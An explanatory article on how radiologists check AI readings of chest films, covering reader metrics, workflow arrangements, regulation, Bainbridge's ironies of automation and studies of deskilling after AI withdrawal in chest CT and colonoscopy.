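# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and radiologists who check AI readings of chest films

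## How chest films are read with AI

A chest film, or chest radiograph, is an X-ray image of the chest. Doctors order one for a persistent cough, breathlessness or fever, after an accident, or to check that a tube is in the right place. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, studies the film and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. Since the late 2010s, hospitals have been adding AI readers, software that takes a medical image and returns findings, probabilities or a draft report. In most hospitals that use them, a radiologist is still responsible for the result and therefore has to check it.

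In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant makes its operators' job harder, because they watch a system that rarely fails, lose their skills in the meantime, and must take over when it does fail. She called this an irony of automation. Whether it holds for radiologists who check AI readings of chest films depends a good deal on which part of the reading a hospital leaves to them, and hospitals can divide the work in several different ways.

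### What the radiologist looks for

A technologist makes a chest film by sending X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Bone and fluid stop more of the beam than air does, so they look white and the lungs look dark. The radiologist searches the lungs for nodules (small round spots, some of them cancers) and for consolidation, where fluid or pus has replaced air, as in pneumonia. Fluid or air can also collect in the pleura, the thin double lining around the lungs. Air there is called a pneumothorax and can make the lung collapse. The radiologist also checks the bones, the outline of the heart, the mediastinum (the compartment between the lungs) and the hila (where airways and vessels enter the lungs), and compares all of it with earlier films.

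A chest film flattens everything between the X-ray tube and the detector into one picture, so a rib, a collarbone or the heart can hide a nodule. Some findings are missed for this reason. Others are plainly visible on a second look, but the radiologist overlooked them or mistook a shadow for an old scar. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes human errors as often perceptual, or due to fatigue or distraction. Radiologists also recognize an error called satisfaction of search, which *Implementation of AI in radiology* defines as missing further abnormalities after finding a first one. For example, a radiologist might report pneumonia but miss the nodule above it. Estimates of the average human error rate range from 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Knowable Magazine, but they cover all kinds of diagnostic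 images, not just chest films.

AI does not get tired, but it makes other kinds of errors, and Deena Mousa describes several in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress. One pneumonia detector for chest films did worse when the disease was mild, or when fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung looked like pneumonia. Another, trained on films from a single hospital, did substantially worse at a different hospital. The hope is that pairing a radiologist with AI will help because their errors only partly overlap.

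### What an AI reader returns

The simplest output is a score for each finding, usually between 0 and 1. The product may show this score as a probability or convert it into a yes or no. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she prefers a confidence estimate to a yes or no because no radiologist can know the intricacies of several AI systems.

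Many products also mark the image with a box or an outline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one of these for chest films in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). That product locates four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila, and abnormalities of the pleural space. Some AI readers add a heat map that colours the regions which most influenced the score. Radiologists have reason to be wary of these maps. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a result in which some heat-map methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect, at locating disease on chest films.

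Most radiology AI products answer one question about one type of image, so a radiologist who runs many of them gets a list of separate answers. Draft reports are meant to describe the film as a whole. In June 2026 the company Aidoc won an FDA "breakthrough device designation" for software that reads chest films and drafts report text on more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Its competitor Harrison.ai announced that November that its own drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*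 (2026).

### Counting right and wrong readings

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest films, one per patient, and 100 of the patients have lung cancer. An AI reader finds 90 of the cancers, and a radiologist working without it finds 80. Both also raise false alarms by reporting cancer in patients who have none. These numbers are illustrative.

| Reader | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Cancer-free films passed |
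|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reader | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Radiologist | 80 | 20 | 495 | 9,405 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding for whom the reader reports it. The AI's sensitivity is 90 percent, higher than the radiologist's 80 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding for whom the reader does not report it. Of the 9,900 cancer-free films, the AI correctly reports no cancer on 8,910, a specificity of 90 percent. The radiologist does so on 9,405, a specificity of 95 percent.

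The reference standard is the judgment of which 100 patients really had cancer, and readings are marked right or wrong against it. It may come from a biopsy, a later CT scan, or a panel of experts looking at the same film, and the choice of method can change the score.

Prevalence, the share of films that show the finding, strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Here it is 1 percent. The AI correctly classifies 90 percent of the films with cancer and 90 percent of those without, but only 90 of the 1,080 films it flags, one in twelve, show cancer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues showed radiologists and residents 120 chest films, 60 of which contained malignant nodules. At that prevalence, nine out of ten of the same AI's alarms would be correct. A radiologist who learned to trust the AI in the experiment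 would be badly prepared for a hospital where 1 percent of films show cancer.

The decision threshold is how likely a finding must seem before a reader reports it. If the hospital lowers the AI's threshold, the AI might find 95 cancers but also raise 1,980 false alarms. This increases sensitivity and reduces specificity without changing how well the software can tell sick patients from healthy ones. Radiologists have thresholds too, but nobody can set them directly.

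Researchers compare readers independently of their thresholds by using the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the share of pairs, each made up of one cancer film and one other film, in which the cancer film gets the higher score. The 100 cancer films and 9,900 others make 990,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means 940,500 pairs are in the right order, with each tie counting as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC doesn't depend on threshold or prevalence, a hospital can't use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect.

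None of these measures shows which cancers each reader misses. The ten cancers the AI misses may all be among the twenty the radiologist misses, or there may be no overlap.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen and has two jobs left. One is to judge the 1,080 marked films and dismiss the 990 false alarms. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says this sorting of true detections from false ones can slow radiologists down. The other job is to search the 8,920 unmarked films. These contain ten cancers, or one in every 892 films, so a radiologist who skipped the search would seldom notice any harm.

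The radiologist can instead read the film first and see the AI's output only after settling on an opinion. This saves no reading time, because the radiologist still does all the original work and must also decide every disagreement, but it gives each film a second look. The radiologist misses twenty cancers and the AI misses ten, so the AI must flag at least ten of the radiologist's twenty. It will also flag at least 495 cancer-free films that the radiologist had rightly passed. In one variant, the radiologist sees the AI's findings only if they differ from the finished report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a prospective study that tested the general idea in routine breast screening. Two people read each mammogram, and if both passed it but the AI flagged it, an arbitrator decided. The clinics found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with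 few additional recalls.

Where the AI drafts the report first, the radiologist receives finished prose, compares it with the film, corrects it and signs. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong sentences, which can be checked against the image. If the draft leaves out a nodule, the radiologist will find it only by reading the film as if there were no draft, which would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. According to the same review, early systems have produced clinically acceptable drafts under constrained conditions.

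AI can also sort the queue, which radiologists call triage. It moves suspicious films to the front, and a person still reads every one. In September 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to one such product, which flags chest films suspicious for lung collapse or air in the mediastinum (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). The gains in waiting time look large in simulations. In one, the average delay for critical findings on chest films fell from 11.2 days to 2.7. In another, the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest waits could grow unless the hospital took precautions, since a film that the AI wrongly ranks as harmless goes to the back. Waits fell less in a real deployment on CT scans for clots in the lung, from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. Triage also affects the reading itself somewhat,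 because a film's place in the queue reveals how the AI rated it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes this as a problem for trainees, who lose the chance to look at the film before they know the AI's assessment.

In the last arrangement, the AI issues normal reports without a radiologist, who reads only the remaining films. A hospital would presumably choose the lower threshold for this, at which the AI finds 95 cancers and raises 1,980 false alarms. The radiologist then reads 2,075 films instead of 10,000, and cancer is several times as common among them. The other 7,925 are reported as normal, including five from patients with cancer. Radiologists don't monitor these films unless the hospital adds a spot check, so they have no chance to catch those five. Zając and colleagues, who observed and interviewed 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, found interest in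 a milder version, in which the AI filters out the normal films and junior radiologists verify them. The discussion of dividing films between radiologist and AI covers how such schemes have performed.

### How common this is in late 2026

The best figures come from Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists surveys the head of every radiology department. All of them answered the latest survey, for which the college began collecting data in September 2025, according to its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments use AI, up from 69 percent in 2024, and 58 percent use it to point out features on scans, according to the college's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that 11 percent of departments use AI for drafting and that only 24 percent of those say it reduces their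 workload, though this is the highest share for any use of AI in radiology that the census covered.

American figures are patchier. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices after its September 2026 update, 76 percent of them for radiology, but a listed device may have few users. The data firm MedScout concluded in November that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity during a shortage of radiologists, not to replace them, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The one large figure for chest films specifically comes from a manufacturer, DeepHealth, which puts the European use of its chest-film reader at more than 2.8 million examinations a year. These figures show that AI is common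 in radiology departments, but they do not give the share of chest films that a radiologist reads with AI, which is probably a good deal lower than the share of departments that own AI.

### Who must sign

In the United States, hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must follow section 482.26 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It says that the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service "must sign reports of his or her interpretations" (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2020), and it makes no provision for an interpretation that belongs to no person. FindLaw's *Condition of participation* shows the same wording in January 2025. The signer need not be a radiologist, because each hospital's medical staff decides which tests require a radiologist's specialised knowledge.

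The FDA requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign off when the software is assistive or does triage, as Mousa explains in her Works in Progress essay. Autonomous software does not need a physician, but its maker must show that it will reject images it can't read reliably, such as blurred ones. One of the few products to meet this requirement screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Many malpractice insurance contracts also now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed.

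The European Union has no single rule on who signs a radiology report. Its radiation protection law, Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom, requires member states to ensure that every medical exposure takes place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. The practitioner may be a doctor, a dentist or another health professional entitled to the role under national rules. National rules therefore largely determine who signs and whether a report can go out without anyone having looked at the image. In September 2026 the company Vara obtained a European product certificate, valid in 32 countries, for software that reports normal breast-screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The certificate allows Vara to market the software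 for that use, but clinics must still follow their own country's rules on clinical responsibility.

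## Bainbridge's argument and how far a reading room resembles a plant

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is five pages long and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, where control-room operators keep an industrial process on target, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Engineers automate a plant to depend less on its operators, but the remaining operators become more important.

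### Her premises

Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever engineers know how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about what support the operator will need. The operator also has to cope with the designer's mistakes. Usually, the operator's remaining duties are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it isn't.

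Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. These skills fade with disuse, so a good operator who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

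Finding the fault depends more on knowledge than on manual skill. When a fault is new, the operator has to work out a strategy from an understanding of how the plant behaves. People recall knowledge less well the less they use it, and Bainbridge thought this kind develops only through practice and feedback, not in a classroom. She therefore worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, and the automation was "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have.

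Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process, which for Bainbridge meant the predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out from the latest readings. Because this picture takes time to build, operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

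Bainbridge also concluded from vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 that, after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

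A plant with frequent alarms gives its operators daily practice, but one that almost never fails gives them none. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She qualified this with "perhaps", and some caution was warranted, because she cited studies on the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators and on lapses of attention, but none that measured operators losing a skill.

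### The impossible task

Bainbridge had a separate argument that applies even to an alert, practised operator. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. The computer uses more variables and more exact criteria, and works faster than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, Bainbridge asked, "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

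If this is right, it counts against having radiologists check an AI reader that outperforms them. But the argument does not justify the step from "worse overall" to "worse on every case". In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gives a hypothetical example from chest CT in which an AI reader detects 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90 percent, yet a radiologist will still find some of the 5 percent that the AI missed. The radiologist is a useful monitor despite being the worse reader. Checking for missed nodules would be impossible only if the radiologist also missed every nodule that the AI missed.

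Radiologists can correct the AI because they make different errors from it, but the task is still hard. On a yes-or-no question, the reader who makes fewer mistakes overall is also right in most of the disagreements. A radiologist who knows only that the AI is better should therefore defer to it every time, and would then correct nothing. To correct it, the radiologist needs some reason to suspect that it has misread this particular film. Nina Kottler, the radiology executive quoted earlier, told Knowable Magazine that a radiologist might know, for example, that a certain tool is wrong on 30 percent of scans in which the patient moved. An earlier film or a detail of the patient's history could also provide a reason, if the AI did not have it. Bainbridge's question is still a good one, but it has an answer, which varies from film to film.

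The radiologist's errors also have to stay different from the AI's once its answer is on the screen, and they may not. Mica Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, points out that people tend to anchor on a machine's recommendation and then gather information for or against it. A radiologist who would have found a nodule alone might therefore miss it after seeing that the AI marked nothing. The danger is smallest when the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's marks or draft report.

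### Her remedies, and a case in which help made things worse

Bainbridge wanted alarms, "even alarms on alarms", where somebody must notice a rare event quickly, though she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, the accident investigator Barry Strauch describes how this happened on a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine on its way to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the water.

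To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need one that closely matches the plant to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. She thought a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap.

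People often suggest relieving an operator's boredom by giving the operator more to react to. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it. The operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer gave them extra work. The study is weak evidence, since Bainbridge gave it one sentence and no figures, and her source was a talk at a 1980 NATO symposium in Denmark, but it does identify extra work that a buyer of AI software could easily overlook.

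The burden comes from deciding and checking together, because monitoring without deciding can be light work. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings*, simulated landing approaches in poor visibility. The pilots' workload was lowest when they monitored an automatic approach and highest when they were actively flying. Bainbridge also cited an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that help is most useful when the workload is high.

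A radiologist who reads the film first and then consults the AI is in much the same position as Ephrath's operators. When the AI's output is available from the start, the results are more mixed. At a hospital in South Korea, radiologists read chest films for two months with AI and two months without. They were faster overall with AI, especially on normal films, but appeared to take longer when the AI detected an abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *AI could save radiologists chest x-ray interpretation time*. In a test with five radiologists, covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, AI made three of them significantly faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, but did not improve overall accuracy. Extra false alarms made some pairings of radiologist and software less accurate on nodules and pleural fluid.

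The longer readings of flagged films look like the added work of checking that Ephrath reported. The time saved on normal films is harder to interpret, because a radiologist who searched as carefully as before and also checked the AI would need more time. Some of the saving may come from quicker report writing, but some probably comes from radiologists searching for less time when the AI has marked nothing, which is a different problem from the one Ephrath reported and possibly a worse one.

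### How the argument has held up

Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, and he matched her premises to later accidents. On one cruise ship, the second mate thought the automatic steering had gone wrong and took over by hand. His corrections made the ship swing harder until it heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had said an out-of-practice operator might do almost exactly this to a plant. Her remedies did not always work. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost at once in the control room, but for more than 17 hours the operators misread them as a harmless gap in the flow. They called in their supervisors, who misread them too.

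Strauch picked accidents that fit the argument, so they show that its mechanisms are real but not how often they cause harm. He also reported that serious accidents had become rarer. In the early 1980s it was not unusual for the United States to have two or three major air transport accidents a year, but when he wrote, the country's last fatal jet airliner accident had been in 2013. Automation can make flying safer even if it makes takeovers more dangerous, provided takeovers become rare enough. Strauch still expected the ironies to remain unresolved as long as designers cannot guarantee a system without faults.

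Endsley likewise judged that Bainbridge's observations still held after 40 years, and added five ironies specific to AI. One of them, that AI is "still not that intelligent", has dated quickly. Others become more troubling as AI improves. For example, she argues that more capable AI leaves people less aware of what is going on and less able to tell that they are unaware, so they don't look harder when they should.

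The evidence from controlled experiments is less settled. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They concede that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

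Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed nuclear crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews scored higher on situation awareness and handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure was in a plant valve and the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also objected that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

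The objection about the valve is the important one for radiology. When an AI reader misses a nodule, the support itself has failed, which is the situation the 18 studies tested and the nuclear experiment did not. But radiologists have far more in common with licensed crews than with laboratory volunteers. Jamieson and Skraaning have also written that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models were of little use for predicting performance. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the definitions in use are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad.

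The premise that operators lose their picture of the system under automation is uncertain even in cockpits. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator with a slowly failing engine and a build-up of ice. The pilots noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, though this result was marginal, and the difference for the engine was not significant. Some pilots flying by hand noticed late, apparently because they had been correcting for the problem without realising it.

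### Where a reading room differs from a plant

Bainbridge warned that the right remedy depends on the case. The factors she listed included how fast the process changes, how quickly and how often it fails, and how much it costs to shut down. A reading room looks better than a plant on several of these.

The premise about the lost picture is much weaker for chest films, because a film does not change while someone reads it. A radiologist who opens a film after the AI has read it can see everything that one who opens it first can see. This holds whether the AI marks the film, gives a second opinion or only sorts the queue. When the AI drafts the report, the radiologist can still rebuild the picture but may not bother, because the draft already reads well enough.

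Time pressure is also milder in a reading room than in a plant. A radiologist can usually stop for five minutes over a difficult film, ask a colleague or recommend a CT scan. Bainbridge ended her paper by remarking that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". The pressure on radiologists comes mostly from the queue. In a comparison on 758 chest films, five radiologists averaged 34.2 seconds per film unaided and 19.8 seconds with an AI draft, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. At those speeds, a hundred films take 57 minutes unaided and 33 minutes with the draft. A department that plans its staffing around 33 minutes puts its radiologists under some of the time pressure that plant operators face.

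Radiologists can also still see the raw evidence, because an AI reader leaves the film unchanged, whereas a plant controller can hide a fault by correcting for it. They can look at the spot the software marked without retracing how it reached its score. This weakens the part of the impossible-task argument that concerns speed, above all when the AI marks a location. Seeing the film helps less when the AI may have picked up something that people cannot see. Charles Kahn, editor of the journal Radiology: Artificial Intelligence, described the doubt this creates to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something" that the AI has identified?

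A reading room is worse than a plant in one respect, because the AI reader is also the alarm. A fault in a plant will often change a temperature or pressure, and an alarm can respond to that even if the controller does not. When the AI misses a nodule, the screen looks just as it does for a healthy chest. The software can visibly reject a blurred image, but it cannot flag a missed nodule, because it would have to detect the nodule to do so. Only another reader, human or machine, could catch the miss. The vigilance premise is therefore strongest when radiologists search films that the AI has left unmarked, or look for omissions in a draft. It is weaker when they read first, because the AI has not yet given them a reason to relax.

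The premise about unused skills depends even more on the arrangement. Plant operators stop controlling the process when the automation starts, but radiologists who read first, or whose AI only sorts the queue, still read every film themselves. Those who read with AI marks on the screen still practise reading, though they perhaps get less practice at searching. Those who correct AI drafts mostly practise correction. Radiologists get poor feedback in all of these arrangements. They may learn of a missed cancer months later or not at all, while operators running a plant by hand often see the result of an action within seconds. This makes lost skill harder to notice, but feedback was poor before AI too, so automation did not cause the problem.

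Practice is easier to arrange in a reading room than in a plant. A department can hide the AI's output on some films in each session, which corresponds to the short period of hands-on control that Bainbridge suggested. An archive of old films with known outcomes works well as a simulator, because a stored film is the same as a new one and a trainer can include as many rare findings as needed. But the archive will not contain a new software version's errors until someone has discovered them, a limit Bainbridge saw in every simulator. Shutting down is also easier than in a plant, because a radiologist who distrusts the AI can read the film without it, if they still have the skill.

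Her premise about leftover tasks fits radiology, though the tasks left to radiologists are substantial and make up most of the job. Works in Progress calls single-finding models "islands of automation" and adds that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. On a single film, however, the division of work between software and radiologist can be quite arbitrary. For example, the four categories of the DeepHealth software described earlier do not include broken ribs, so a radiologist who uses it gets no help finding them.

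The arrangement in which the AI issues normal reports by itself is the furthest from Bainbridge's plant. Nobody monitors the films that the AI passes, so nobody has an impossible or tedious monitoring task. The radiologist still reads films, but a different mix of them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, note that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the common assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without affecting the rest of the work. She came close when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Her operators saw their plant running normally all day, but radiologists who seldom see a normal chest might gradually forget how much normal chests vary and begin to report harmless variations as disease.

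## Deskilling and what happens when the AI is taken away

Deskilling, which Bainbridge took as a premise, is a loss of unaided skill that comes from working with automation. Measuring it in radiology requires taking the AI away from people who have used it for some time and testing how well they read alone. Researchers have done this with chest CT and colonoscopy, and some found a clear drop in what doctors detected, but it is much less clear whether the doctors had lost skill.

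### What can look like deskilling

A radiologist who misses more after the AI is taken away may have changed how they search rather than lost skill. Someone used to seeing marks on the screen may wait for them, or stop checking the edges of the lungs. Old search habits could return within days or weeks, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. In a pilot study, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), radiologists' reading time, the length of their gaze path and their coverage of the lung fields all changed depending on whether AI marks were present. But comparing films with and without marks can't show whether these changes persist after the AI is removed.

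The radiologist's decision threshold may also have moved. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest films, the radiologist found 80 of 100 cancers and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose that after a year with AI the same radiologist, reading alone, finds only 70. If there are still 495 false alarms, the radiologist has become worse at telling cancer from harmless shadows. If there are only about 246, the radiologist has probably just become stricter. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, measures the ability to tell two kinds of case apart as

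d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. The original radiologist has a d′ of 2.49. So does the one who finds 70 cancers with 246 false alarms, while the one who finds 70 with 495 has a d′ of 2.17. A study that counts only how many findings radiologists report cannot distinguish between them.

While in use, AI can change radiologists' threshold for reporting a nodule. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* reports that after one hospital introduced AI, the detection rate for nodules on chest CT rose from 39.3 to 55.2 percent and the false positive rate rose from 2.4 to 9.8 percent. If those radiologists returned to their old threshold when the AI was off, they would report fewer nodules without having lost any skill.

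Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this "upskilling inhibition". In the New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, Rosenbluth reports that Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calls it "never-skilling". A test that compares skill before and after AI use can't detect it, because these trainees have no pre-AI baseline.

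### Three radiologists reread 980 CT scans

The closest study to a chest-film withdrawal study is one on chest CT, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). It used 980 scans that three senior general radiologists had reported before they ever used AI on chest CT. The radiologists then used AI to look for lung nodules in their routine work for about 26 months. After they stopped, each of them reread their own old scans from the images alone. They read the same scans a third time after three months without AI.

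| Reading | Use of AI | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical report | Not yet started | 370 (37.8%) |
| First reread | Just stopped after about 26 months | 260 (26.5%) |
| Second reread | Stopped for three months | 423 (43.2%) |

The odds of reporting a nodule were about 40 percent lower just after the AI was withdrawn than in the original reports, and about 25 percent higher three months later. Nodules of 5 mm or less accounted for most of the difference.

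The same people reported nodules on 110 fewer of the same scans, which would be alarming if they were missing real nodules. But Wu and colleagues had no reference standard, so nobody knows how many of the 980 patients had nodules, and they present their results as changes in reporting, not in sensitivity. Nodules of 5 mm or less are seldom cancer, and radiologists differ over whether the smallest are worth mentioning, so a stricter or laxer threshold for reporting would show up among these small nodules.

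The original reports also differed from the rereads because they went to a doctor who was treating a patient, and the radiologist probably knew why that doctor wanted the scan. The rereads had no consequences for anyone. A radiologist might put in less effort when no patient is waiting, which would lower the count, or search harder for nodules because the study is about nodules, which would raise it. This objection applies only to comparisons with the original reports. Both rereads took place under much the same conditions, and the largest change, from 260 scans to 423, is between them.

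That change is also hard to interpret because all the radiologists did the readings in the same order. By the last one, they had already seen every scan twice, most recently about three months before. They probably didn't remember many of the scans, but they had practised the task and may have guessed what the study was about. No radiologists who had never used AI did the same rereads for comparison, so it's impossible to say how much a third reading alone raises the count. With only three radiologists, one having a bad month could account for much of the drop, even though the 980 scans make the estimates look precise.

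The results fit a temporary change in search or threshold better than they fit deskilling. Lost skill can come back with practice, and three months of reading CT without AI is practice, but that doesn't easily explain why the radiologists recovered to above their baseline. Their threshold for calling something a nodule may have become stricter and then laxer. A more speculative explanation is that 26 months of AI marks taught them what a 4 mm nodule looks like but also let them stop searching for it, so they did better than ever once they started searching again. In either case, they would have kept the ability to see nodules.

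A temporary drop in performance can still harm patients. Wu and colleagues warn of a vulnerable period when the AI goes down or a hospital changes its workflow. If the AI stops working, the hospital has to rely on its radiologists that same day and can't wait three months for their performance to recover.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI for colonoscopy draws a box around suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI, their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in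 which they found at least one adenoma, was 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients). In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The colonoscopy study was observational, though some secondary accounts call it a randomised trial. The confusion is understandable because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. But the study mainly compared patients who had colonoscopies without AI before its introduction with patients who had them without AI afterwards, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

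Workload rose after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Endoscopists with that many more patients may hurry, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

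The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised detection. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

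The results from the days with AI also give some reason to doubt that deskilling caused the decline. In those same three months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI, less than the 28.4 percent they had found without it in the autumn. An earlier randomised trial of the same product had found a relative gain of about 20 percent, which would have raised the autumn rate to about 34 percent. Busier endoscopists or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI, which is what happened. Deskilling could also do this if the endoscopists searched less well even with the AI on, so these results don't rule it out. Budzyń and colleagues take the low rate with AI as a warning that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse.

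The five women among the endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the centres with the highest starting rates could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good run is followed by a more ordinary one.

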